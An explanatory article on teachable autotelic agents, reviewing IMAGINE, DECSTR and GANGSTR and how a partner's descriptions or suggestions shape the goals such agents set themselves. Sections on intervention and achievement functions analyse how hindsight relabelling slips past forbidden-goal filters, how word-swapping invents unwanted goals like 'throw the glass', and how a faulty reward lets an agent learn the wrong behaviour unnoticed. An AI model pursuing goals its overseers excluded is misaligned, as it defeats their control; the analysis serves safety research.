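# Teachable autotelic agents and how people can shape the goals they set themselves

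## What autotelic agents are and what teaching them means

An autotelic agent is a learning system that sets its own goals, practises them and rewards itself when it reaches them. The word joins the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). The agent is typically a program that controls a simulated robot or a character in a simulated world. If the agent is teachable, a second party, called the social partner, can also change which goals it forms and which it pursues. The partner can do this by describing what the agent has just done, suggesting something to try, demonstrating a task or judging the outcome. In early experiments the partner was a scripted program, and language models can now fill this role. Researchers hope that it will eventually be an ordinary person with no training in machine learning.

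The term "autotelic" comes from psychology. Luc Steels, in *The Architecture of Flow*, traces it to Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied painters, rock climbers and surgeons absorbed in hard activities that often brought them neither money nor status. Csikszentmihalyi thought such people keep going because the challenge matches their skill, whereas too much challenge makes them anxious and too little bores them. In 2004 Steels turned this into a design rule for robots, the autotelic principle. His agents track their own skill and adjust the difficulty of what they face to match it. Later work focused on goals instead. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe autotelic learning as a process in which the learner generates, selects, orders and tries out its own learning goals.

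In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind, which would be simpler than one simulating an adult's, and then educating it. In *Toward Teachable Autotelic Agents*, a roadmap first circulated in 2021, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent with goals of its own is better suited to this kind of teaching than a standard learning agent.

### Goals in reinforcement learning

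Most of these agents learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the state of its world, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to maximise the total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, because a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. Ordinarily, an engineer writes a reward function that encodes a single task. Without that function, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, most such agents would learn nothing, and once the policy is as good as it can get, the behaviour stops developing.

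*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated robot arm facing five blocks on a table. The arm controls the velocity of its gripper and fingers, and observes the positions and movements of the gripper and blocks. An engineer can write a reward for putting the red block on the blue one. The arm will then learn to do that, but the reward won't train it to do anything else.

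A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as an additional input, so that one policy can serve many arrangements. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact representation of the desired outcome, and R is an achievement function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has reached it. For the robot, z might be target coordinates for the red block, and R might return 1 when the block is within some tolerance of them and 0 otherwise. Alternatively, z might list relations between blocks, such as "red above blue", and R would check whether each relation holds. If z is a sentence, R is a classifier that determines whether the scene fits it, and the agent may have to learn R from examples.

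A goal's meaning depends more on its achievement function than on its label. If the label reads "red on blue" but the function returns 1 whenever the two blocks touch, the robot will practise making them touch. Anyone who wants to know what such an agent is pursuing has to check the function as well as the label.

With goals defined this way, the quantity that a goal-conditioned policy Π maximises is

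J(Π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | z) ], with z drawn from D and aₜ = Π(sₜ, z).

The agent draws a goal z from the distribution D, and its policy chooses each action from the current state and that goal. The discounted rewards that the achievement function R returns are added up, then averaged over many goals and episodes. In ordinary multi-goal reinforcement learning, engineers fix the goals and supply the reward functions. An autotelic agent controls D, and in more ambitious designs it also learns R.

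Training maximises J over the policy, not over D. An agent that picked its goals to maximise J would settle on something it had already mastered and repeat it forever. Goal sampling, the rule by which the agent draws its next goal, therefore needs another criterion. Intrinsic motivation, a built-in drive that works without any outside task, provides one. There are two broad families of these drives. Knowledge-based drives reward surprise, novelty or better prediction, and an agent can have them without representing any goal. Competence-based drives reward getting better at goals the agent has set, and Colas and colleagues reserve the word "autotelic" for agents with these drives.

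### The loop, one episode at a time

Each episode starts with the blocks scattered on the table. The agent needs a goal space, the set of all goals it can represent. In simple designs, the available goals are the arrangements the agent has already encountered. Other designs generate new goals, for instance by recombining the words of familiar sentences.

From these the agent draws one goal, such as having the red block above the blue one. "Choosing" a goal means only this draw. The draw may be uniform, or it may favour goals of medium difficulty or goals on which the agent's success has recently been changing (a quantity called learning progress). The policy then moves the arm. Early in training the arm moves clumsily, and the red block ends up beside the green one. The achievement function compares the scene with the goal and returns 0.

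The agent stores the whole sequence of states and actions in memory and learns from it. Much of the efficiency comes from hindsight relabelling. The movements failed to put red on blue, but they show how to put red beside green. The agent attaches that goal to the old sequence, recomputes the reward, and trains on the sequence as a success. Before the next episode begins, it updates the policy and, depending on the design, the goal representations, the achievement function and the sampling rule.

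Colas and colleagues list four things an agent could learn about its goals: how to represent them, which ones make up the goal space, how often to choose each, and how to test for success. They call any architecture autotelic if it chooses its own goals, and observed in 2020 that only a few learned all four. By their generous standard, even Agent57, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that selects a balance between outside reward and intrinsic reward at the start of each training episode, is autotelic if the selecting mechanism counts as part of the agent. An agent described as "setting its own goals" may therefore be inventing outcomes nobody thought of or choosing from a list that an engineer wrote.

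### Why an agent that teaches itself needs teaching

Sigaud and colleagues hold that a fully autonomous agent would be useless and perhaps dangerous. The robot shows why it could be useless. Novelty and learning progress don't measure what anybody wants. If the robot's competence is rising fastest at nudging blocks towards the edge of the table, it will spend its time on that and become very good at something that doesn't interest its owner.

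The worry that autotelic agents could be dangerous is related to how hard they are to predict. Colas and colleagues write that these agents are hard to evaluate because the space of possible behaviours may become intractable for the experimenter, which they call "perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents". People who value open-ended learning want outcomes they could not have listed in advance, while people responsible for a machine want to know that it will pursue only goals they would accept. These wishes hardly conflict when an agent has only five blocks on a table to move, but they could when it can affect more of the world.

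Sigaud and colleagues propose that people teach autotelic agents by influencing their goals, rather than by replacing those goals with a reward for each task. Rewarding each task would burden the teacher, who would have to monitor progress and supply new tasks along a potentially endless course of learning. If a partner can change what the agent represents as a goal, or how often it samples one, the agent can practise alone, and a single remark may guide thousands of unsupervised episodes. Goals also suit human teachers because people readily say what outcome they want but seldom which joint velocities would produce it.

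The model for teaching autotelic agents is how children learn. In direct instruction an adult sets the child's tasks, while in free play the child decides what to do. Guided play, or assisted discovery, lies between them: the child keeps the initiative while an adult arranges the scene, comments and suggests. Drawing on education research, Sigaud and colleagues say that children acquire skills better through guided play than through either of the other two. They map the three modes onto AI as follows.

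Direct instruction corresponds to interactive reinforcement learning, in which a human tutor drives the agent with demonstrations, instructions or feedback. Such agents are social but have no goals of their own. Free play corresponds to the autotelic agents described above, which have goals but learn alone. Guided play corresponds to teachable autotelic agents. A separate line of work studies agents called inferential social learners, where tutor and learner each model the other's beliefs and intentions. These agents handle subtle teaching signals well, but generally do not learn in an open-ended way.

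Some work already occupied the middle position. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) sets out a research programme in developmental robotics that combines reinforcement and imitation learning under a model of intrinsic motivation. Its learner receives data from tutors but also decides when to ask for help and whom to ask, which is a form of guided play in which the learner starts the exchange. Akakzia and colleagues cite work on intrinsically motivated robots by Nguyen and Oudeyer from as far back as 2012.

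How far the analogy with children holds is an empirical question. The roadmap's most direct support for it comes from the five-block robot, which learned best when a partner suggested the goals for a moderate share of its episodes, rather than none or all. The partner was a program with a complete map of the possible arrangements, so the result supports mixing the robot's own goals with suggested ones but doesn't show whether a person would guide it as well.

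### The roadmap's checklist

Sigaud and colleagues use studies of how adults tutor children to derive a list of properties that a teachable autotelic agent and its tutor should have.

A teachable autotelic agent should set its own goals, keep finding new ones, learn from few examples, break large problems into smaller ones, and understand and use language. It should also be pragmatic, which here means inferring more from a teaching signal than its literal content. If a tutor makes an extra effort to point at the blue block, a pragmatic learner infers that the blue block matters.

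The tutor should maintain a model of what the learner can do, sustain its motivation, and keep it within the zone of proximal development. This is psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the problems a child can solve with help from someone more knowledgeable but not yet alone. For a robot that can reliably stack two blocks, a stack of three is probably inside the zone and a stack of five outside it. The tutor should also demonstrate a task rather than merely perform it. In a tutoring study that the roadmap relies on heavily, none of the 30 children blindly copied the tutor's movements, and they imitated only acts they could already perform fairly well. On this account, a good demonstration shows an idealised version of what the child was already attempting.

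The last group of properties concerns how tutor and learner communicate. They have a social channel for words, gaze and feedback, and a task channel for what they do with the objects. Tutor and learner should each send and receive information through these channels. In the roadmap's terms, a learner is transparent when it makes its own state visible by asking a question or trying the task in front of the tutor.

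Sigaud and colleagues then assess three systems. IMAGINE turns a partner's descriptions into goals and recombines them into new ones. DECSTR represents goals as spatial relations between blocks and later learns to connect sentences to them. GANGSTR is the five-block robot, which trained with a suggestion protocol called Help Me Explore (HME). The table summarizes their assessments.

| Property | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR with HME |
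|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and practises its own goals | yes | yes | yes |
| Breaks a goal into sub-goals | no | no | yes |
| Partner's signals steer exploration during training | yes, through descriptions | no | yes, through suggested goals |
| Partner can motivate it towards one goal rather than another | no | no | yes |
| Partner keeps a model of the learner | no | no | yes |
| Command of language | simple patterns only | simple patterns only | no language |
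| Infers the intention behind a teaching signal | no | no | no |
| Communicates its own understanding to the partner | no | no | no |

None of the three systems had real command of language, drew inferences about what its partner meant, or could tell the partner what it had understood. Their partners only described goals or gave instructions about them, so none of the systems learned from pedagogical demonstrations. Sigaud and colleagues regard the systems as complementary and expect that combining them would fill several of the gaps, though command of language would still be missing even if the abilities of inferential social learners were added.

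These verdicts call for caution because the assessors had built the systems. Akakzia, Colas and Sigaud co-wrote both the roadmap and the paper on GANGSTR. Some entries are also debatable. The roadmap credits GANGSTR with sensitivity to "task-based" tutoring, which it defines as the tutor performing or showing the task. But Akakzia and colleagues say plainly that they wanted a partner who does not show the agent how to act. The partner only names arrangements to aim for.

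A larger gap, which none of the properties covers, is that the partner in all three systems was a program, although the roadmap is meant to let non-expert users orient an agent's learning. The roadmap reports that untrained people teach in ways far from what the algorithms expect, a well-known weakness of interactive reinforcement learning. A scripted partner cannot reveal that problem, because its programmers know what the learner needs.

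All of this describes the field between 2020 and 2023, and the language gap has narrowed since. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) brought language models into autotelic learning, and *MAGELLAN* (2025) used predictions of learning progress to guide agents that are themselves language models through large goal spaces. Such agents can write entire goals in ordinary sentences. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that the implementation or the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives) always constrains these goals, however vague the wording. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studies whether Eko, a language-model agent, invents tasks, experiments or plays without being prompted to. A partner can simply talk to agents like these, but talking may not change their goals, or the change may not last.

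### Three places to intervene

People can try to influence a self-directed agent by changing which goals it can represent, changing which ones it tends to choose, or forbidding it to choose some of them.

Changing what an agent can represent means changing its goal space or its achievement functions. A robot that hears "you put red on blue" and learns to recognise that situation can then pursue it as a goal whenever it chooses. Leaving out the means to represent an outcome prevents the robot from aiming for it, but this is a weak protection. The robot may still knock a block onto the floor while pursuing another goal, and an agent that recombines familiar words may construct the missing goal on its own.

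People can change which goals the robot tends to choose by reshaping the distribution D, through suggestions, approval or a different sampling rule. This sets a soft preference, which makes a goal less likely without excluding it. A discouraged goal can still come up repeatedly over a long training run. If the robot draws such a goal once in a thousand episodes on average, it will pursue that goal about ten times in ten thousand.

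Forbidding the agent to choose certain goals is a hard restriction. D(z) must be 0 for every z in the forbidden set and stay 0 however D changes as the agent learns. Nothing in the standard loop guarantees this, so someone has to add a check that recognises forbidden goals. The agent, or a filter around it, must therefore be able to represent precisely what the agent may not pursue. Someone also has to define the forbidden set. Thirty yes-or-no relations describe the five blocks, and Akakzia and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 of the combinations are physically possible. Nobody will approve those one at a time, so the restriction has to be a rule that covers cases its author never looked at.

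Hindsight relabelling can teach a robot a skill even if it never selects the corresponding goal. A robot that isn't allowed to choose "block on the floor" can still knock a block to the floor by accident, relabel the episode with that goal, and train on it as a success. A restriction meant to keep the robot from becoming good at something therefore has to cover relabelling too.

The teaching that Sigaud and colleagues propose shapes how an agent represents goals and which ones it chooses, and it requires the agent to be receptive. GANGSTR is fully receptive and immediately pursues any goal its partner suggests. The roadmap counts this as a shortcoming and calls for arbitration, in which the agent weighs a partner's goals against its own, so that some agents would be more teachable than others. Arbitration would not determine which suggestions the agent should refuse, and without a set of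 forbidden goals, a careless or malicious partner can steer it as easily as a good one.

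## Learning goals from a partner's descriptions and inventing new ones

A partner can influence an agent's goals without suggesting any. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) presents IMAGINE, a system in which the partner only comments on what the agent has just done. The agent turns these comments into goals it may pursue later. It starts with no language or list of tasks and never receives instructions or outside rewards. In the experiments, the partner was a script with direct access to the state of the simulation, and no person took part.

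### How a description becomes a goal

Playground, the simulated world built for IMAGINE, is a flat square. The agent is a small disc that can slide around and close a gripper on whatever it touches. Each scene holds three objects, which can be animals, plants, furniture or supplies of food and water. Objects come in 32 types and are red, blue or green. An animal grows if the agent brings it food or water, a plant grows only with water, and furniture never grows. The agent observes each object's type, colour, size and position but not its category, so it can learn that a lion is an animal or a rose is a plant only from the partner's sentences.

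The sentences use three verbs (go, grasp and grow), and 256 of them describe something the agent can achieve, such as "go bottom left", "grasp any blue thing" or "grow green animal". The researchers held back 64 of these for testing, leaving 192 for the partner to use.

At the start of an episode, the agent picks a sentence as its goal and announces it. The partner sets out the objects the goal requires and adds random ones as distractions. After the agent acts, the partner says every sentence in its repertoire that fits the final scene. If the agent ends up holding a red door, the partner says "you grasp red door", "you grasp any door", "you grasp any red thing" and several others. The agent removes the "you" from each sentence and adds the rest to its known goals.

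The descriptions also train the achievement function. The agent stores the final scene with each sentence the partner uttered as a positive example, and with each known sentence the partner left out as a negative one. A language encoder, which trains at the same time, converts the sentence into a vector of 100 numbers. The achievement function then computes

R(s, g) = 1 if f(sᵢ ⊙ α(g)) > 0.5 for at least one object i, and 0 otherwise.

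Here sᵢ lists the features of object i and of the agent's body, and α(g) is a list of weights between 0 and 1 that depends on the sentence. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the weights filter what the function takes into account. For "go top" they let through the agent's vertical position, and for a "grow" sentence they let through the change in an object's size. The network f is the same for every object, so what it learns from grasping doors carries over to lamps.

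Once the achievement function, a learned classifier, is reliable, the agent can practise without the partner's commentary. The agent uses the same function for hindsight relabelling. For each remembered step, it scans 40 candidate goals, and with probability one half it looks for one that the function classifies as achieved in the scene and relabels the step with it. The function also determines the reward for the relabelled step.

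### What a partner controls by describing

Sigaud and colleagues point out that the partner's choice of which interactions to describe guides which goals the agent learns to represent. They also defend using descriptions instead of instructions, arguing that parents mostly teach language by describing and rarely by giving a command and then a reward. Colas and colleagues add that someone who doesn't know what effects are possible in a world can't list instructions for it but can still describe what happened.

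How strongly the partner's comments steer the agent depends on how the agent samples goals. Without imagination, IMAGINE draws uniformly from its known goals, so a sentence the partner has uttered a thousand times is as likely to be chosen as one uttered once, although the extra examples do improve the achievement function. A partner who wants the agent to spend more time on doors would have to describe doors in more ways. For example, "grasp red door", "grasp blue door" and "grasp green door" count as three goals in the draw, while "grasp any door" counts as one.

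Silence gives the partner much less control. Suppose the partner never mentions grasping a fly because it doesn't want the agent to do it. "Grasp a fly" is then missing from the agent's known goals, but the agent also has no example that marks this outcome as unwanted.

Suppose a partner who has often described the agent grasping lamps stops doing so to show disapproval, hoping that the agent will lose interest. IMAGINE never deletes a known goal, so the agent is as likely as before to choose "grasp any lamp". Worse, the silence corrupts the achievement function. The agent assumes that the partner mentions everything true of a scene, so each time it grasps a lamp and the partner says nothing, it records the scene as an example of *not* grasping a lamp.

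### Inventing goals by swapping words

IMAGINE can also set itself goals that no partner has described. *Towards Vygotskian Autotelic Agents*, a thesis that includes the system, describes learning goals from others as the communicative use of language and inventing goals as the cognitive use. The rule IMAGINE uses to invent goals draws on construction grammar, a theory that children first imitate whole phrases and then discover which words can replace one another.

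The rule finds pairs of known sentences that differ in exactly one word and treats the two differing words as equivalent. It then replaces words in known sentences with their equivalents and keeps any sentence that isn't already known. The rule doesn't use the words' meanings.

Take a household robot that uses this rule. Its owner has described five things it has done:

- throw the ball
- grasp the cushion
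- grasp the glass
- grasp the tap
- grasp the ball

The agent treats cushion, glass, tap and ball as equivalent because "grasp the cushion", "grasp the glass", "grasp the tap" and "grasp the ball" differ only in their last word. It also treats throw and grasp as equivalent, because "throw the ball" and "grasp the ball" differ only in the verb. Swapping the noun in "throw the ball" then gives three new goals. "Throw the cushion" usefully extends what the owner taught. "Throw the tap" is impossible because the tap is fixed to the sink. "Throw the glass" is possible, but the owner would strongly object.

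The owner couldn't have spotted the problem by checking the five descriptions one at a time, because each is harmless. The dangerous goal depends on "grasp the ball", which is the only sentence that links the throwing to the rest. Had the owner left it out, the rule would have produced nothing new, and the robot would have missed the cushion as well. Nor would it help to never say "throw the glass", since the owner never did. (A language model that writes goals needs no such link, because it already has the words and has seen them in countless combinations.)

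Playground has no throwing, but the rule works the same way there on a larger scale, producing 136 new sentences from the 192 taught ones. Colas and colleagues list all the new sentences, which are grouped by kind below.

| Kind of invented goal | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable, and among the 64 held-out goals | 56 | grow any tree |
| Growing a piece of furniture | 44 | grow red lamp |
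| Growing food or water | 12 | grow any water |
| Places outside the partner's grammar | 12 | go center top |
| Malformed or contradictory | 12 | grasp red blue thing |

The paper says that 45 per cent of the imagined goals are achievable, although 56 out of 136 is 41 per cent. By either figure, the agent cannot achieve most of the goals it imagines. When imagination is on, the agent draws with equal probability from its known and its imagined goals. If each set gets half of the episodes, about 29 per cent of all episodes go to goals that the agent cannot achieve. Each imagined goal also comes up more often than each known one, roughly once in 272 episodes compared with once in 384, because there are fewer imagined goals.

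The eight held-out goals that the rule misses all contain the word "flower". The partner never uses that word, and the rule can only rearrange words the agent already has. Withholding a word therefore limits the goals the agent can invent more than withholding a sentence does. The agent can still pick up flowers while pursuing a broader goal, because the partner describes grasping red things and grasping plants, and a red flower is both.

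One of Playground's ten animals is called "human". Grasping it is among the taught goals, and the swapping rule treats "human" as interchangeable with "lamp" and "rose" because all three words fit the same slot. This is harmless in a world of coloured shapes, but a robot working among people would need something other than sentence patterns to distinguish a person from a lamp.

The partner also helps with goals it would never describe. It sets up the scene for whatever goal the agent announces, so if the goal is to grow a plant, the partner provides both the plant and the water. A human partner who heard "throw the glass" could decline to fetch a glass. The scripted partner cannot refuse, so the experiments don't show how much control a partner could gain by refusing.

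### What imagination changed in the experiments

The main experiment compared agents that began to imagine goals early (after 6,000 episodes), halfway through (after 48,000) or never. Each condition had ten runs of roughly 100,000 episodes. The researchers then gave the agents each goal 30 times and recorded how often they succeeded.

Agents achieved the taught goals 95 per cent of the time in scenes they had never encountered. On the held-out goals, agents that had imagined new goals succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for agents that hadn't. With ten runs, a difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

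Much of that gain comes from one skill, growing plants. Growing plants other than flowers accounts for 44 of the 64 held-out goals, but the partner only describes growing animals. Before the agents start imagining goals, they treat plants like animals and bring them food as often as water, so they succeed about half the time. They do very well on the twelve held-out goals that combine familiar words in a straightforward way, such as "grasp red tree", and fail on the eight flower goals. These success rates alone would give an average of about 53 per cent, close to the 51 per cent that the agents scored without imagination.

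When the agents start setting themselves goals like "grow red tree", their achievement function returns 1 only if the tree gets bigger. Food never makes it grow, and over thousands of episodes the agents learn to bring water. Nobody told them that plants need water, or that plants can grow. In a public review for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer gave a plausible explanation for the improvement: a test of success that generalizes to new cases is easier to learn than a behaviour that does. Growth looks the same in a tree as in a lion, but the agents have to cause it in different ways.

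If this explanation is right, imagination should not help an agent whose achievement function or policy doesn't generalize to new goals. The experiments support this for the policy. When Colas and colleagues replaced the policy that handles objects one by one with a "flat" network that takes in the whole scene at once, the agent's success rate on held-out goals was 15 per cent with imagination and 17 per cent without.

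Colas and colleagues also compared different methods of inventing goals. In the table, which gives their reported figures, "coverage" is the share of held-out goals that a method invents, and "precision" is the share of its invented goals that are achievable.

| How the agent imagines | Coverage | Precision | Success on held-out goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swapping | 87% | 45% | better than without imagination |
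| An oracle that supplies exactly the held-out goals | 100% | 100% | about the same as word swapping |
| Word swapping with half of the results removed | 44% | 45% | better than without imagination |
| Word swapping with extra nonsense added | 87% | 30% | no significant improvement |
| Random strings of familiar words | about 0% | about 0% | no significant improvement |

An agent can evidently waste much of its time on impossible goals and still benefit, but the margin is narrow. When precision fell from 45 to 30 per cent, the improvement was no longer significant.

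The third row matters most for anyone hoping to limit what an agent learns. In that condition, a filter stopped the agents from ever imagining a random half of the goals. Colas and colleagues found that, among plant-growing goals, the agents did not do statistically significantly worse on the blocked goals than on the ones they had practised. Agents that practise growing a blue tree evidently also learn most of what they need to grow a red one. Removing a sentence from the goal space prevented the agents from choosing that goal, but they could still carry it out. However, the filter blocked goals at random, and nearly every blocked goal was similar to others that remained. Blocking a whole family of goals might well have a larger effect.

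Imagining goals also made the agents explore more. The researchers counted interactions that an observer would take for purposeful, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. Agents that imagined goals had more interactions related to the held-out goals. They also brought supplies to furniture more often, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll. The furniture count is weaker evidence than it seems, since 44 of the invented goals were to do exactly that, and the oracle, which invented no such goals, didn't raise the count.

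The held-out goals also test whether a partner can control which goals agents set by not mentioning some outcomes, although the researchers didn't design them for that. The partner never described 64 of the possible outcomes. Agents without imagination could already bring about roughly half of these on request, but would never have chosen them as goals. With imagination, 56 of the 64 entered the pool from which the agents picked their own goals, and the success rate across all 64 rose to about three quarters. For those 56, the partner's silence only delayed their entry into the pool. The other eight, which involved flowers, never entered it because the partner had never used the word "flower".

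### When the achievement function is wrong

The partner never describes the goals an agent invents, so the agent receives no examples of them. Its reward for these goals depends entirely on how well the achievement function generalizes to new combinations of words.

Colas and colleagues measured this separately, by training the function on 50,000 recorded episodes and testing it on scenes from other episodes. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the function catches. A perfect classifier scores 1. The function scored 0.98 on taught goals and 0.64 on held-out ones, with a wide spread of ±0.22 on the latter. An F1 of 0.98 means about four errors for every hundred successes correctly recognised, while 0.64 means about 112. A flat version of the function scored 0.60 even on taught goals, which the researchers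 considered too poor to train a policy.

The average obscures a large difference between goals, because the function extended well to four of the five kinds of held-out goal but badly to the flower goals. To grasp "any flower", the agent would have to infer that the new word refers to the object that matches none of the words it has learned. The function did not do this, and the agents never learned to.

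An F1 score doesn't distinguish missed successes from false alarms, which have very different consequences. If the reward function misses a success, the agent gets no reward for watering the tree and making it grow, so it loses some practice time. If the function produces false alarms, for instance by rewarding the agent whenever water touches a lamp, the agent learns to water lamps instead of growing the tree.

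Hindsight relabelling can spread such a mistake. The function selects old episodes that seem to satisfy a goal, so if it is wrong about the goal, it selects and rewards the wrong episodes. The agent's own success rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent computes it with the same function. Colas and colleagues suggest that agents could use learning progress on imagined goals to focus on those they can actually learn. That would reduce the time spent on goals like "grow red lamp", provided the function correctly keeps returning 0 for them. If the function gave false positives, the agent couldn't distinguish progress towards the wrong outcome from real progress.

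They also propose, as future work, to train several achievement functions and discard any goal on which they disagree. Disagreement is a reasonable sign that a sentence is meaningless, but it has little to do with whether anyone wants the goal. For example, several functions that learned "throw" from balls may agree on when the robot has thrown a glass. They would be right, but the goal would still be unacceptable, and making the functions more accurate would only make the robot better at throwing glasses.

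### How much describing is enough

By default, the partner was present at every episode and described everything that was true. Colas and colleagues relaxed both assumptions, ran each condition five times, and compared the results with those of agents that received the full commentary but had no imagination.

Imaginative agents matched the yardstick when a partner was present at a random tenth of the episodes. They did significantly better than the yardstick when the partner instead attended the first tenth and then left for good. The total amount of description was the same in both cases, so teaching early helped more than spreading the teaching out. This makes sense for an agent that can take over its own training once its achievement function works.

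In two other conditions, the partner gave only one true description and one false one, either in every episode or in half of them. The agents again matched the yardstick. The false description matters because, when the partner said so little, the agent could no longer assume that everything unmentioned was untrue.

The results are encouraging for human teachers but leave them a lot of work. At ten seconds per episode, a person would need about 28 hours to comment on a tenth of the 100,000 episodes, and would have to list every applicable sentence each time. A partner who mentions only one true and one false thing per episode has less to say but must attend at least half of all episodes.

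In all of these tests the partner's statements were correct. One NeurIPS reviewer asked why the team hadn't also tried inaccurate descriptions, and the paper leaves unreliable feedback to future work. People make mistakes, use several words for one thing and comment on whatever catches their eye. In the sparse conditions, the partner was silent at random or said less about everything, so the tests also don't show what happens when someone deliberately leaves out certain kinds of outcome. Reviewers also found it hard to tell whether the method would work elsewhere, because the world was small, with only 256 sentences, and the architecture received its objects already separated.

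### Goals from descriptions since 2025

Recent work still uses descriptions of what happened as goals, but in most of it the agent no longer chooses its own goals.

The system most similar to IMAGINE is in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), which uses a scripted tutor to train a simulated robot with two wheels and a crane-like arm. The tutor commands a goal such as "push red cube" and rewards the robot for reaching it. If the robot reaches another goal by accident, the tutor names that goal. The robot also gets an internal reward for seeking out experiences that change its predictions, including predictions of what the tutor will say.

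The tutor taught 60 of the 180 possible commands. The robots eventually succeeded on the other 120 commands 85 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for robots without the curiosity reward. With twice as much training, the robots without the reward reached 81 per cent, so curiosity mainly saved time. Vocabulary size made a greater difference. When Tinker and colleagues cut the vocabulary from six verbs, six colours and five objects to four verbs, four colours and three objects, and again taught a third of the combinations, success on untaught commands dropped to 29 per cent. A partner with a richer vocabulary therefore helps a learner go further beyond what it was taught, which can be good or bad.

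The same team tested exceptions, which matter when teaching a robot, for example, that it may throw anything except the glass. They swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" required the robot to be near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine out of ten robots first got some of these right, then got worse as they learned the general pattern, and later recovered. Final success on the exceptions averaged 51 per cent and ranged from 5 to 90 per cent between robots. The experiment suggests that a robot may follow an exception early in training and then break it as its general competence improves, although swapped meanings aren't prohibitions and the goals came from the tutor.

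Other teams have replaced the scripted commentator with a language model, as in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025). In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a physical robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When most attempts at a task fail, a second model takes a video of one failure and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction that the robot did carry out. A separate query then scores the whole batch of attempts against the new instruction, and the robot trains on the result alongside its original task.

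A model asked to describe a video will nearly always describe something, even if the robot only twitched. Xu and colleagues therefore let the model answer the first query by saying that nothing meaningful happened, and the second by saying that it is unsure. Removing any of these safeguards reduced the benefit in simulation. On the physical arm, success on the commanded task rose from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent for the same training without the descriptions.

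One of their simulated tasks was to close a microwave. The robot couldn't do it at first, so the describing model labelled other things it did as successes, including "pull the microwave door open". The robot therefore trained on doing the opposite of what it had been told. Xu and colleagues think that this helped, since both tasks involve the same door, and the robot did later learn to close it. But the labelling was automatic, and nobody had checked whether people wanted the robot to practise opening the door.

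Two other systems check more strictly whether a description is true. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) writes new instructions for the whole route a navigating agent took and checks that they match it, whereas older methods typically relabelled only the end point. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels the failed runs of language-model agents. It accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two independent language models are each sufficiently confident that the run achieves it. IMAGINE did not need such checks because its partner never made mistakes.

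Combining familiar words into new goals remains difficult. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists following such goals as an open challenge and cites a result in which even leading language models reached only about 75 per cent coverage under such constraints. Improvement there would make invented goals more reliable but not more acceptable. If a robot threw a glass across the kitchen, "throw the glass" would accurately describe what it had done, so a checker like AgentHER's would probably accept it as a training goal.

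## Suggesting goals to agents that describe the world with fixed predicates

IMAGINE could invent goals nobody wanted because it could recombine any words it had heard. Designers can prevent this kind of invention by fixing in advance the terms an agent uses to describe the world. DECSTR (2020) and GANGSTR (2022), the two block-moving robots that the roadmap assessed, work this way. Their goals consist of yes-or-no statements about blocks on a table, and the agents can't add a statement or change what one means. In all the experiments below, the partner was a script rather than a person.

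### Thirty-five goals from two words

A predicate is a yes-or-no property or relation. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) gave the agent DECSTR two predicates, "close" and "above", which they took from research on the spatial relations infants grasp early in life. DECSTR has three blocks, so there are three "close" statements, one for each pair, and six "above" statements, because the order of the blocks matters. A configuration records whether each of these nine statements is true. For example, if the blue block sits on the red one and the green block stands right next to them, all three "close" statements are true, "blue above red" is true, and the other five are false.

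Nine yes-or-no answers allow 2⁹ = 512 different lists, but only 35 are physically possible. For example, two blocks can't each be above the other.

| Arrangement of the three blocks | Configurations |
|---|---|
| No block above another | 8 |
| Stack of two, with the third block away from it or close only to its base | 12 |
| Stack of two with the third block close to both, or a pyramid | 9 |
| Stack of three | 6 |

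Nobody had to write down these 35 goals or program a reward for each. The achievement function returns 1 if the current configuration matches the goal. Akakzia and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the designer doesn't need to foresee every possible behaviour or know which ones are achievable. It also means that nobody has looked at the goals one by one. With five blocks, as in GANGSTR, the same two predicates allow about 70,000 configurations.

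The predicates limit which goals the agent can set. DECSTR can't aim to put the red block to the left of the blue one, or to set a block down gently, because no combination of its nine predicate values describes either goal. It also treats any two scenes with the same values as the same goal. For example, three blocks spread out in a line and three spread out in a triangle both count as "all apart".

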